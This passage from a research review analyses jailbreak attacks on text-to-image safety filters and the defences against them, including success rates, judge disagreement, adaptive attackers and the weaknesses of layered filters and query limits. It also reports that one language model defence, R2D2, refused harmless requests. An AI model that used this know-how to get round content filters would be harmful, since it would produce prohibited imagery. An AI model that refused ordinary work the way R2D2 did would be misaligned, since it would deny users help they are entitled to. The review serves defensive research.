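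Only about one in ten prompts transferred to AdvUnlearn, compared with 40% to 77% for every other pair, yet prompts prepared on AdvUnlearn transferred best of all. These results suggest that AdvUnlearn is harder to attack, so a prompt that succeeds there expresses the unsafe content strongly enough to work on less protected models. A change of text encoder is a less likely explanation because it should hinder transfer in both directions.

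The selection of prompts may exaggerate this asymmetry. For each model, Liu and colleagues started with prompts that had failed on that model without an attack. A prompt that fails on AdvUnlearn might already succeed on SLD-MAX, so some of the 77.05% may not be due to the attack. Testing the unaltered prompts on all four models would have shown how much.

Liu and colleagues also tried newer generators and two online services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, but they show only example pictures and give no success rates. The Midjourney and DALL·E 2 results for Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models are also only examples, without success rates. These examples prove that a prompt can transfer, but they don't measure how often that happens.

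### A test on GPT-image-2

Li and colleagues also entered prompts from all the attacks into GPT-image-2, an OpenAI model whose text encoder and filters they did not know. ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses this model, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*.

Li and colleagues call the test "sampled" without giving its size. The sample was almost certainly 45 prompts per attack, less than a third of the main test set, because every percentage in their table is a multiple of 1/45. For example, 2.22% is one prompt out of 45, and 17.78% is eight. A sample of 90 could produce the same percentages only if all 30 reported counts happened to be even.

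| Attack | Returned a picture | MHSC, one picture | MHSC, four pictures | Q16, one picture | Q16, four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 100% | 0% | 13.33% | 13.33% | 33.33% |
| DACA | 93.33% | 0% | 2.22% | 2.22% | 13.33% |
| SneakyPrompt | 82.22% | 8.89% | 11.11% | 4.44% | 33.33% |
| U3-Attack | 82.22% | 0% | 17.78% | 4.44% | 35.56% |
| PGJ | 77.78% | 2.22% | 20.00% | 4.44% | 22.22% |

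MMA-Diffusion has the highest bypass rate, at 100%, but with one picture per prompt, MHSC classified none of its results as unsafe. The prompts had probably lost much of their meaning for this generator, since the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the original requests was 0.212, compared with 0.269 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 behind ShieldGemma. A bypass is not necessarily a filter error when the resulting picture is harmless.

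The attack may not explain the 100% either, because Li and colleagues did not report how many of the original prompts GPT-image-2 accepted. If it accepted most of them, the altered wording was hardly necessary. If it refused them all, the alteration got them past the filters but usually lost the intended picture.

With four pictures per prompt, MHSC classified at least one picture as unsafe for six of MMA-Diffusion's 45 prompts (13.33%). This is consistent with the 0% for single pictures. If each picture had a 3.5% chance of being judged unsafe, at least one of four would be unsafe about 13% of the time, while 45 single pictures would contain none about 20% of the time. The higher rate applies to a user who can easily generate several pictures per prompt.

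But some of the increases are too large for this explanation. Four pictures can at most quadruple the expected success rate of one, but U3-Attack's rate as measured by Q16 rose eightfold, from two prompts to 16. The single pictures may have been unusually harmless by chance, or the two tests may have differed. With one of the open-source filters, U3-Attack did slightly worse on SDXL with four pictures than with one (12.00% against 13.33%), which would be impossible if the single picture were among the four.

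### When the image judges disagree

Q16 flagged an unsafe image for 15 of MMA-Diffusion's 45 prompts on GPT-image-2, while MHSC did so for only six, so their results differed on at least nine prompts. Their results matched much more closely on Stable Diffusion 1.5 behind ShieldGemma. Each classifier counted 46 successes among the 48 prompts that passed the filter, so they agreed on at least 44.

The pictures may explain this. Judges can easily agree on an explicit picture, but a generator that only partly follows a prompt, or makes the result milder, produces more borderline cases. Li and colleagues did not have people check the GPT-image-2 pictures, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

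False alarms alone could account for many of Q16's detections. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Q16 flagged 6.4% of harmless pictures. If the same rate applied here and errors were independent, it would flag at least one of four harmless pictures about 23% of the time (1 − 0.936⁴ ≈ 0.23). About ten of 45 prompts would then appear successful even if none produced an unsafe picture. The actual false-alarm rate for these pictures could be higher or lower, and errors on four pictures from one prompt are probably related. Even so, the 33.33% can't be taken as the share of prompts that produced unsafe content.

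Choosing the stricter judge would not solve the problem, because the ranking of the judges changes with the pictures. Yang and colleagues applied Q16, MHSC and the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion to the same generator, version 1.5:

| Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Q16 | MHSC | Built-in checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 1 | 73.2% | 75.1% | 54.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4 | 84.9% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
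| Written by people | 1 | 46.1% | 31.4% | 32.3% |
| Written by people | 4 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 61.9% |

Q16 and MHSC gave almost the same success rate for MMA-Diffusion, but Q16's rate was about 15 to 18 percentage points higher for the human-written prompts. No fixed correction can therefore convert one judge's success rate into another's. Generating four pictures per prompt narrowed the gap between the judges for MMA-Diffusion, because a judge that missed one unsafe picture could still flag one of the other three.

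### Other commercial services

Older figures for commercial services look much more alarming. In tests from 2023, Yang and colleagues reported success rates of 83.33% on Midjourney (25 of 30 original requests) and 90.00% on Leonardo.Ai (27 of 30). They prepared ten MMA-Diffusion prompts for each request and counted the request as successful if any of the ten worked. Six people judged the pictures, which avoids the problems with automatic judges.

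The rates for individual prompts were considerably lower. The table shows the share of prompts that passed each service's moderation and the share that also produced the intended content within four images.

| Theme | Prompts | Midjourney, passed | Midjourney, succeeded | Leonardo.Ai, passed | Leonardo.Ai, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 50 | 22% | 4% | 64% | 38% |
| Bloody content | 30 | 55% | 28% | 100% | 87% |
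| Horror | 90 | 70% | 41% | 100% | 86% |
| Racism | 30 | 63% | 10% | 100% | 73% |
| Politics | 50 | 66% | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Well-known people | 50 | 100% | 49% | 100% | 58% |

The percentages are approximate because some of the original values don't correspond to a whole number of prompts. The average success rate, weighted by the number of prompts, was about 32% on Midjourney and 72% on Leonardo.Ai. If Midjourney's 32% had applied independently to every prompt, ten prompts would have produced at least one success for 98% of requests. The actual figure was 83%, so some requests were much harder than others. The 4% for sexual content on Midjourney is only two prompts.

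Both services accepted every prompt meant to depict a well-known person, but the pictures did not always show the right one. The attack avoided people's names, and pictures meant to show Joe Biden often showed Barack Obama instead. The altered prompts apparently conveyed the general idea of an American politician more reliably than a particular person.

Midjourney in 2023 and GPT-image-2 in 2026 cannot be ranked on these figures. The tests that produced the 83% and 90% success rates allowed ten different prompts per request and used human judges, while the GPT-image-2 test used one prompt per request and automatic judges.

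Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent commercial generators in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. On a scale where higher is safer, Google's Nano Banana Pro fell from 60.00% on ordinary unsafe prompts to 54.00% under attack, although the report describes this change as an improvement. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 fell from 47.94% to 19.67%. Commercial generators differ widely, and a good score on ordinary unsafe prompts does not guarantee a good score under attack.

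*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 74.47% for prompts in plain language, so an attacker may not need an algorithm.

### OpenAI's own tests

A provider can measure things that outsiders can't, such as which filter caught a request and what the generator would have drawn without it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes two layers of protection. Classifiers check the request before it reaches the image model. A model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies then checks the inputs to the image model and the finished picture.

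OpenAI tested these layers with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The table covers the standard mode and the thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
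| Violations the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations either check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the pictures in standard mode were either harmless or caught. This figure is higher than the 96.1% because it includes the 78% of pictures that didn't violate policy, so the 96.1% is the better measure of the filters. The 99.1% is closer to what an attacker would experience, because it also reflects what the generator produces.

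In thinking mode, the filters missed a larger share of the violating pictures, but the final share of unsafe pictures was about the same (0.8% versus 0.9%) because the generator produced far fewer violating pictures. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones.

The two layers appear to miss mostly different pictures, so the second adds nearly as much protection as it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, both layers would miss about 2.9% of violations in standard mode (0.127 × 0.228), or 20 pictures. The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58.

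These figures aren't directly comparable with the attack success rates for GPT-image-2. The card doesn't specify whether OpenAI's test prompts included pseudoword prompts or other algorithmically optimised prompts. It also gives no false-alarm rate for harmless requests, so readers can't tell how many ordinary users the filters inconvenience. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's developer documentation for the model, and the safeguards they encountered may have differed from those in ChatGPT.

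OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) compares two newer models, Flare and Sunburst, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.64% of the prompts with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Flare and 1.09% with Sunburst. For sexual content, the rates were 2.07%, 1.04% and 0.52%.

None of these differences is statistically significant. The evidence is better that the new models produce fewer unsafe pictures in the first place. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 79.4% for Flare and to 77.0% for Sunburst, both significant increases. OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. An attacker who adapts prompts to the new model could achieve a different rate.

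### Unknown filters, silent rewriting and model updates

When an outsider enters a pseudoword prompt into a live service and gets a harmless picture, the text encoder may have interpreted the pseudowords differently, the image model may have drawn them poorly, or the service may have rewritten the prompt first. Only the first explanation concerns whether different text encoders give pseudowords the same meaning.

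Commercial services may rewrite a prompt before generating an image. OpenAI's thinking mode changes adversarial requests, and XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, the project page for the study by Ma and colleagues, describes Nano Banana Pro as modifying prompts to produce safer pictures. Seedream 4.5 tends either to block a request or to return an unsafe picture. Unless the service discloses the rewritten prompt, a tester can't tell whether the attack would have failed with its original wording.

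Rewriting also makes the bypass rate harder to interpret. If a service replaced every request for a horse with one for a meadow and returned a picture each time, the bypass rate would be 100% even though no user received a picture of a horse. The 100% rate for MMA-Diffusion on GPT-image-2 could partly reflect such rewriting, but the test does not establish that it did.

Refusals are as ambiguous here as in the query-only experiments. Li and colleagues could not determine whether the prompt filter or the image filter blocked PGJ's missing images, so they could compare PGJ with DACA only on the whole service, not on each filter. On the open-source systems, they knew the filter and could give every generator the same accepted prompts.

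Results for live services also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the card for Images 2.0 in April 2026 and the one for Images 2.5 in September, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists one for Images 2.6. A provider can also change a filter without renaming the model. If a later test gives a lower success rate, the generator may have improved, the filters may have changed, or the provider may have blocked the published prompts. Even testers who keep their prompts and pictures can't recreate the old service on their own.

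Small samples add to the uncertainty. For MMA-Diffusion's six successes out of 45 on GPT-image-2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 26%. PGJ succeeded with nine prompts, but a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing true rates of 13% and 20% would take about 500 prompts per attack, or 2,000 pictures at four per prompt, and the service would have to stay unchanged throughout the test.

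## Defence experiments

Developers can defend an image generator by retraining the text encoder, checking the prompt embedding for forbidden content, or correcting the picture during generation. How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attacks in the test. *AEIOU* (2024), which presents a defence against unsafe prompts, points out that different attacks manipulate different features of a prompt, so a defence that resists one family of attacks may not resist another. A defence can also make ordinary pictures worse or block harmless prompts, and the attack success rate does not measure either effect.

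### Training an encoder to tolerate typing errors

Two well-chosen typos can move a caption's CLIP embedding a long way. Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained the encoder to reduce this movement. Their method, adversarial training, solves a min-max problem. An inner search finds the typo that moves the embedding most, and an outer step adjusts the encoder's weights to bring that embedding back:

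minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over Sᵢ′ of ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f_θ(Sᵢ′)‖²

Here Sᵢ is a caption, Sᵢ′ is the same caption with at most k characters changed, f₀ is the original encoder and f_θ is the encoder in training. Suppose f₀ gives "a red ball" the embedding (1, 0), while f_θ gives one misspelling (0.6, 0.3) and another (0.2, 0.9). Their squared distances from (1, 0) are 0.25 and 1.45, so the search picks the second misspelling. If training then moves its embedding to (0.8, 0.2), its squared distance falls to 0.08, and the search picks the first misspelling next.

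The fixed target f₀(Sᵢ) prevents the encoder from solving the problem trivially by giving every sentence the same embedding. It also lets developers put the new encoder into an existing generator without retraining the image model.

The inner search has to be fast because training repeats it for every caption. A caption of 50 characters has 101 places for a change, counting the characters and the gaps between and around them. With 95 possible characters, that makes about 9,600 single changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues try only 100. They put a space in 50 random places, keep the place where the space changes the embedding most, and then try 50 random characters there.

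The faster search took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a more thorough search from the group's earlier work. It was almost as useful for training. After one pass through the training data, a small CLIP model classified 59.8% of news items correctly under attack, against 60.2% after training with Charmer. Training with random typos also helped, but in a larger model it raised accuracy under attack by only 9.9 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for the faster search.

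The attack's rule against creating new English words also applies during training. Without it, the encoder could learn that "bear" and "beer" mean the same thing. CLIP classified 74.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly before the training, 72.6% after training with the rule, and 65.5% after training without it.

### What the retrained encoder did for the pictures

Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the retrained encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and attacked captions from COCO with Charmer. The attack used the generator's own encoder in its search, so it could adapt to the defence. The table gives the CLIP score between each generated image and the original caption.

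| Changed characters | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, retrained | SDXL, original | SDXL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Changing two characters lowered the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 8.5 points with the original encoder and by 5.8 points with the retrained one. Retraining prevented about a third of the loss but lowered the score on unaltered captions by half a point. With one changed character, that half-point drop almost offset the benefit. On a second collection, Flickr30k, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower with the retrained encoder when one character was changed (30.37 against 30.72). SDXL gained more from retraining and lost almost nothing on unaltered captions.

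The embeddings improved much more than the pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one changed character, the cosine similarity to the clean embedding rose from 0.56 to 0.87, but the CLIP score rose by only 0.43 points. One possible reason is that the training loss covers only CLIP's single summary vector, while the image model receives vectors for all 77 positions. In the earlier experiments, the distance an embedding moved also poorly predicted the damage to the picture.

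Abad Rocamora and colleagues excluded attacks that replace whole tokens because such changes often alter the meaning, so their results cover misspellings but not the pseudoword prompts of MMA-Diffusion. They also tested a targeted attack on image search, in which changing two characters pushed a query towards an unrelated sentence. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of clean queries and 30.7% of attacked ones, compared with 48.7% and 40.2% for the retrained model.

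A more tolerant encoder also has mixed effects on safety. When two characters were changed in COCO captions, it reduced the share of pictures that triggered Stable Diffusion 1.5's image filter from 2.16% to 0.62%. But if a service uses a keyword list to ban "horse", "hrose" may pass, and an encoder that tolerates typos makes a picture of a horse more likely. Putting a spelling corrector in front of the list is unreliable, since the group's earlier work found such correctors easy to break. A developer who adopts a tolerant encoder should therefore add a filter that checks a prompt's meaning as well as its spelling.

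### Training on continuous changes

The inner search would take even less computation if it changed vectors instead of letters. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training language models against small changes to token embeddings would also protect them against text attacks.

For each harmful request, the method's inner search finds the embedding change that makes a harmful answer most likely. The outer step then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely for the same changed input. A model trained only on this could learn to refuse everything, so one version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. The other, CAPO, uses a loss that penalises departures from the original model's behaviour.

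The tests used three text attacks. GCG appends tokens that it finds using gradients, much as encoder-guided attacks find pseudowords. PAIR has a second language model reword the request after each refusal, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. After CAT training, PAIR succeeded against Zephyr in 10% of cases, compared with 40% against R2D2, an earlier version trained on text attacks with at least 299 times as much computation. No attack in the main test succeeded against Phi-3-mini after CAPO training, but PAIR still often worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral after CAT training. Each test used only 40 requests.

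The same fine-tuning without the changes to the embeddings did not improve robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

R2D2 shows that a defence can look better than it is. It refused "Tell me a story" because the harmful requests in its training data were also phrased as commands, yet it answered the same request when it was phrased politely. Standard knowledge tests did not reveal the problem because they don't use the chat format in which the refusals occur. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests, but they too scored somewhat lower on the knowledge tests.

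For an image generator, these experiments support trying the method but don't predict the result. A text encoder can't refuse, so its training would need a different goal, such as keeping the prompt embedding steady:

minimise over θ: max over ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ r of ‖E₀(e) − E_θ(e + d)‖²

e stands for the clean token embeddings, E₀ for the original encoder and E_θ for the one in training. The limit r matters because replacing a token usually moves its embedding much further than the small changes used in training. In language models, robustness still carried over to text attacks, but CLIP is smaller and has a different task.

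Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that Hou and colleagues (2023) made text classifiers significantly more robust by searching for adversarial examples directly in text during training, rather than in embeddings as earlier approaches had. To test whether the same holds for image generators, researchers could train one copy of CLIP on perturbed embeddings and another on typos, using the same computing budget, and then attack each with both misspellings and pseudowords.

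### Filters that read the prompt embedding

A filter can also take the text encoder's output as its input. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) presents such a filter for generators that use CLIP. Like a keyword list, it checks the prompt against forbidden concepts, but it matches by meaning instead of spelling.

The encoder turns the prompt and each concept into vectors. A small trained layer uses attention to give more weight to the prompt tokens related to the concept. For the concept "horse", the last word of "a girl rides a horse" should count most. The filter blocks the prompt if the resulting vector is close enough to the vector of any concept on the list.

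During training, a language model writes a prompt for each concept and a harmless version of that prompt, such as "a girl rides a bicycle". Training pulls the first prompt towards the concept and pushes the harmless one away. Without the harmless prompts, a measure of how well the filter separates safe from unsafe prompts fell from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

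Liu and colleagues trained the filter only on prompts that name the concept. They tested it on such prompts, on versions that replaced the name with a synonym, and on adversarial versions that replaced it with a string, found by an encoder-guided search, that has nearly the same embedding. Half of each test set was harmless prompts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Filter | Concept named | Synonym | Adversarial |
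|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| CLIP similarity, no training | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Latent Guard was almost as accurate on 145 concepts that were not in its training data. It takes about a millisecond per prompt, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model. Operators can add a concept without retraining, but the filter's accuracy depends on the list of concepts being complete. When Liu and colleagues removed half of the concepts, its accuracy on another collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

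Accuracy also combines missed prompts with wrongly blocked ones, and an operator would need the two rates separately. At 82.9% accuracy, the filter could be blocking anywhere from none to 34% of the harmless prompts, depending on how the errors split between the two types.

GuardT2I, another filter from 2024, uses a language model to translate the embedding that steers the image back into ordinary language, which makes hidden intent easier to detect, according to *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025). If a string of fragments has nearly the same embedding as "a horse", the translation should contain "horse", and a simple check can then block the prompt.

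A filter like GuardT2I works only if its translation recovers the important words. Using a different method from GuardT2I's, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reconstructed captions from CLIP embeddings and recovered 34.4% of the words with the original encoder and 46.4% with one retrained to be more robust. A more robust encoder might therefore also help such a filter, although the experiment did not include one.

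### Meaning or strange spelling

The filter benchmark results suggested that a filter can detect a pseudoword's meaning if it uses vectors like those of the generator's own encoder. The Latent Guard results support only part of this argument. Plain CLIP similarity did no better than chance on adversarial prompts, so CLIP is not enough without training. The language model, which did not use the generator's encoder, was the best filter on these prompts.

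It was also 12 percentage points more accurate on adversarial prompts than on prompts that named the concept openly. This resembles the earlier finding that encoder-guided attacks can make a prompt easier for a text classifier to block. But the harmless half of the test consists of ordinary sentences, so a filter could score well just by rejecting unreadable text. Adding harmless pseudoword prompts as a control, as suggested earlier for text classifiers, would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognising meaning. Latent Guard's results on synonyms don't have this problem, because both halves of that test are readable.

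SafeGuider, a filter by Qi and colleagues, uses a three-layer network to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The network's input is the embedding at the marker that ends the prompt, where CLIP's encoder gathers information from all the earlier tokens. If the network labels a prompt unsafe, a search changes some of its tokens until the network classifies the result as safe, while keeping as much of the harmless meaning as possible. The user then gets a safe picture instead of a refusal.

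Attacks absent from the filter's training data succeeded 1.34% to 5.48% of the time with word substitution and 0.01% to 1.12% with injected symbols. The prompts with injected symbols also had the embeddings least similar to those of harmless prompts, so the filter may partly be detecting that they look unusual. The word substitution results are better evidence of whether the filter detects meaning, but that category is broad. Qi and colleagues include SneakyPrompt in it, while the filter benchmark counted SneakyPrompt as a pseudoword attack.

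SafeGuider produced a picture for 100% of harmless prompts because it is designed never to refuse. If it mistook a harmless prompt for a harmful one, it would change the prompt instead, perhaps turning a brown horse in a field into an empty field. Measures of picture quality and of similarity to the original prompt reveal such errors better than the refusal rate does.

Newer generators make it harder to match a filter to the encoder. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, a filter that reads only CLIP could miss details that reach the image model only through T5. Qi and colleagues name FLUX.1 as a possible target for their method.

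### Correcting the picture as it forms

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, leave the prompt and the generator unchanged and add a second network, SafePatch, to the image model. It starts as a copy of the part of the image model that compresses the noisy picture into features. At each denoising step, the generator adds SafePatch's output to its own noise prediction:

ε̃ = ε(z, t, c) + S(z, t, c, s)

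Here z is the noisy picture at step t, c is the prompt embedding and s is the embedding of an instruction that describes the correction. In a service that bans horses, the instruction might be "replace the horse with a bicycle". For a harmless prompt, S should be close to zero.

To train the network S, Meng and colleagues took unsafe prompts from a public collection, not from an attack algorithm, and had a language model change only the unsafe phrases. They generated pictures from the safe versions and trained S to steer the unsafe prompts towards these pictures. Because each pair of prompts differs only in the unsafe part, S should learn to leave everything else alone. They also used ordinary captioned photographs to train S to stay inactive on harmless prompts.

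The robustness test used prompts from two published attacks. The table gives the share of pictures that automatic classifiers judged unsafe.

| Defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell, violence | Ring-A-Bell, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 96% | 81% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 3% | 70% | 82% |
| InterpretDiffusion | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 36% | 86% | 21% |
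| SafeGen | 57% | 91% | 24% |
| SafePatch | 9% | 24% | 6% |

SafePatch was by far the best defence against Ring-A-Bell, though 24% of the pictures for violent prompts and 6% of those for nudity were still unsafe. Against SneakyPrompt, it came second to Safe Latent Diffusion, which reached 3%, although Meng and colleagues say SafePatch markedly outperformed its competitors there.

They also inspected SafePatch's SneakyPrompt pictures by hand and found none that were unsafe, so the 9% is all false alarms. They report no such inspection for the other defences or for Ring-A-Bell. The true rate for violence may therefore be lower than 24%, but the SneakyPrompt result can't show by how much, because the two attacks produce different pictures.

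SafePatch had a negligible effect on measured image quality. On COCO captions, the CLIP score was 31.46 with SafePatch and 31.28 without it. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, was 24.90 with SafePatch and 25.22 without it. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion raised the distance to 36.46. However, SafePatch needs extra memory and computing time at every step, which could be a problem for a service that has to respond quickly.

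On the I2P prompts, SafePatch reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 27% to 7%. According to the paper, the other defences stayed at around 20%, but its table gives 11% for SafeGen and 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion. For the versions trained separately for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the shares on I2P were 1.54% and 0.82%. The published attacks were tried only on the version for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

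### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these tests reuse attacks that other researchers designed before the defence existed. Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts to the service. *GuardPaint* (2026) makes the same assumption for a wider set of five attacks, covering both pseudoword and rewriting methods. Prompts prepared without regard to the defence give only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

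The same limit applies to Latent Guard. The adversarial prompts used to test it came from a search that used the text encoder but ignored the filter. An informed attacker would look for prompts that both produce the intended image and pass the filter. This should be harder than evading a keyword list, because the image model and the filter rely on the same information. It may still be possible, because the filter's trained layer can make mistakes that the image model doesn't share.

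Qi and colleagues tested attackers who knew about SafeGuider and report a success rate of at most 1.84%, lower than the 5.48% that an ordinary attack achieved in their main test. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so this knowledge should never lower the best achievable success rate. The informed attacks were probably not the strongest possible, or the two tests used different prompts.

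*AEGIS* (2026) reports a more demanding test. Its defence targets fluent prompts that describe forbidden content through something that looks the same, such as a request for a zebra without stripes in the service that bans horses. The defence identifies the attention heads, small units within the image model, that transmit the forbidden meaning to the picture and changes their activity during denoising.

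The simulated attacker knew which heads the defence monitors and could directly change vectors at the end of the prompt. It searched for changes that would keep those heads inactive while staying close to the original prompt embedding. *AEGIS* reports that the attack reduced the activity that triggers the defence but did not produce unsafe images, which suggests that the image model needs these heads to draw the forbidden content.

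This attacker was stronger than a real user because it could submit vectors directly. But the attack was weaker than it could have been, because it rewarded closeness to the original embedding rather than an unsafe picture, and the earlier experiments found that prompts with a well-matched embedding often fail. A search that scored the finished pictures would better test the defence's limits.

Informed attacks on PromptSafe by Jing and colleagues raised its share of unsafe outputs to 9.13% by disturbing the training of its defensive vectors, but a user can't interfere with training. The typo experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues are closer to a realistic threat. Their attacker searched directly on the retrained encoder for text that anyone could type. Retraining reduced the damage from this attack but did not prevent it.

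### Combining defences and limiting queries

Defences that work at different stages should complement each other. The earlier benchmark tested its combination of four filters only against published attacks, and SneakyPrompt was the only one of these that could adapt to the combination.

Adding layers of defence may help less against an informed attacker. Suppose a service uses SafePatch, which lets through 24% of violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, and a prompt filter that misses 10% of them. If the errors were independent, 2.4% of the prompts would get past both. But an attacker who can test candidate prompts against both layers can select those that pass both, so the success rate could be much higher.

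Limits on repeated queries restrict this kind of search. With a 2.4% success rate per attempt, an attacker would succeed at least once 38% of the time in 20 independent attempts and 11% of the time in five. The evidence on detecting such searches is indirect, because the detectors described earlier protect image classifiers rather than image generators.

A query limit also does little against encoder-guided attacks, which need few queries because the search runs offline. If the filter's weights are public too, the attacker can also test prompts against the filter offline. An operator can make this harder by keeping the filter private, even when the encoder is public. Latent Guard's trained layer has only 1.3 million parameters and takes about 30 minutes to train on one graphics card, so an operator could train its own version and replace it regularly. Prompts prepared against an old or public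 version would then have to transfer to the new one, and how often they would transfer has not yet been measured.
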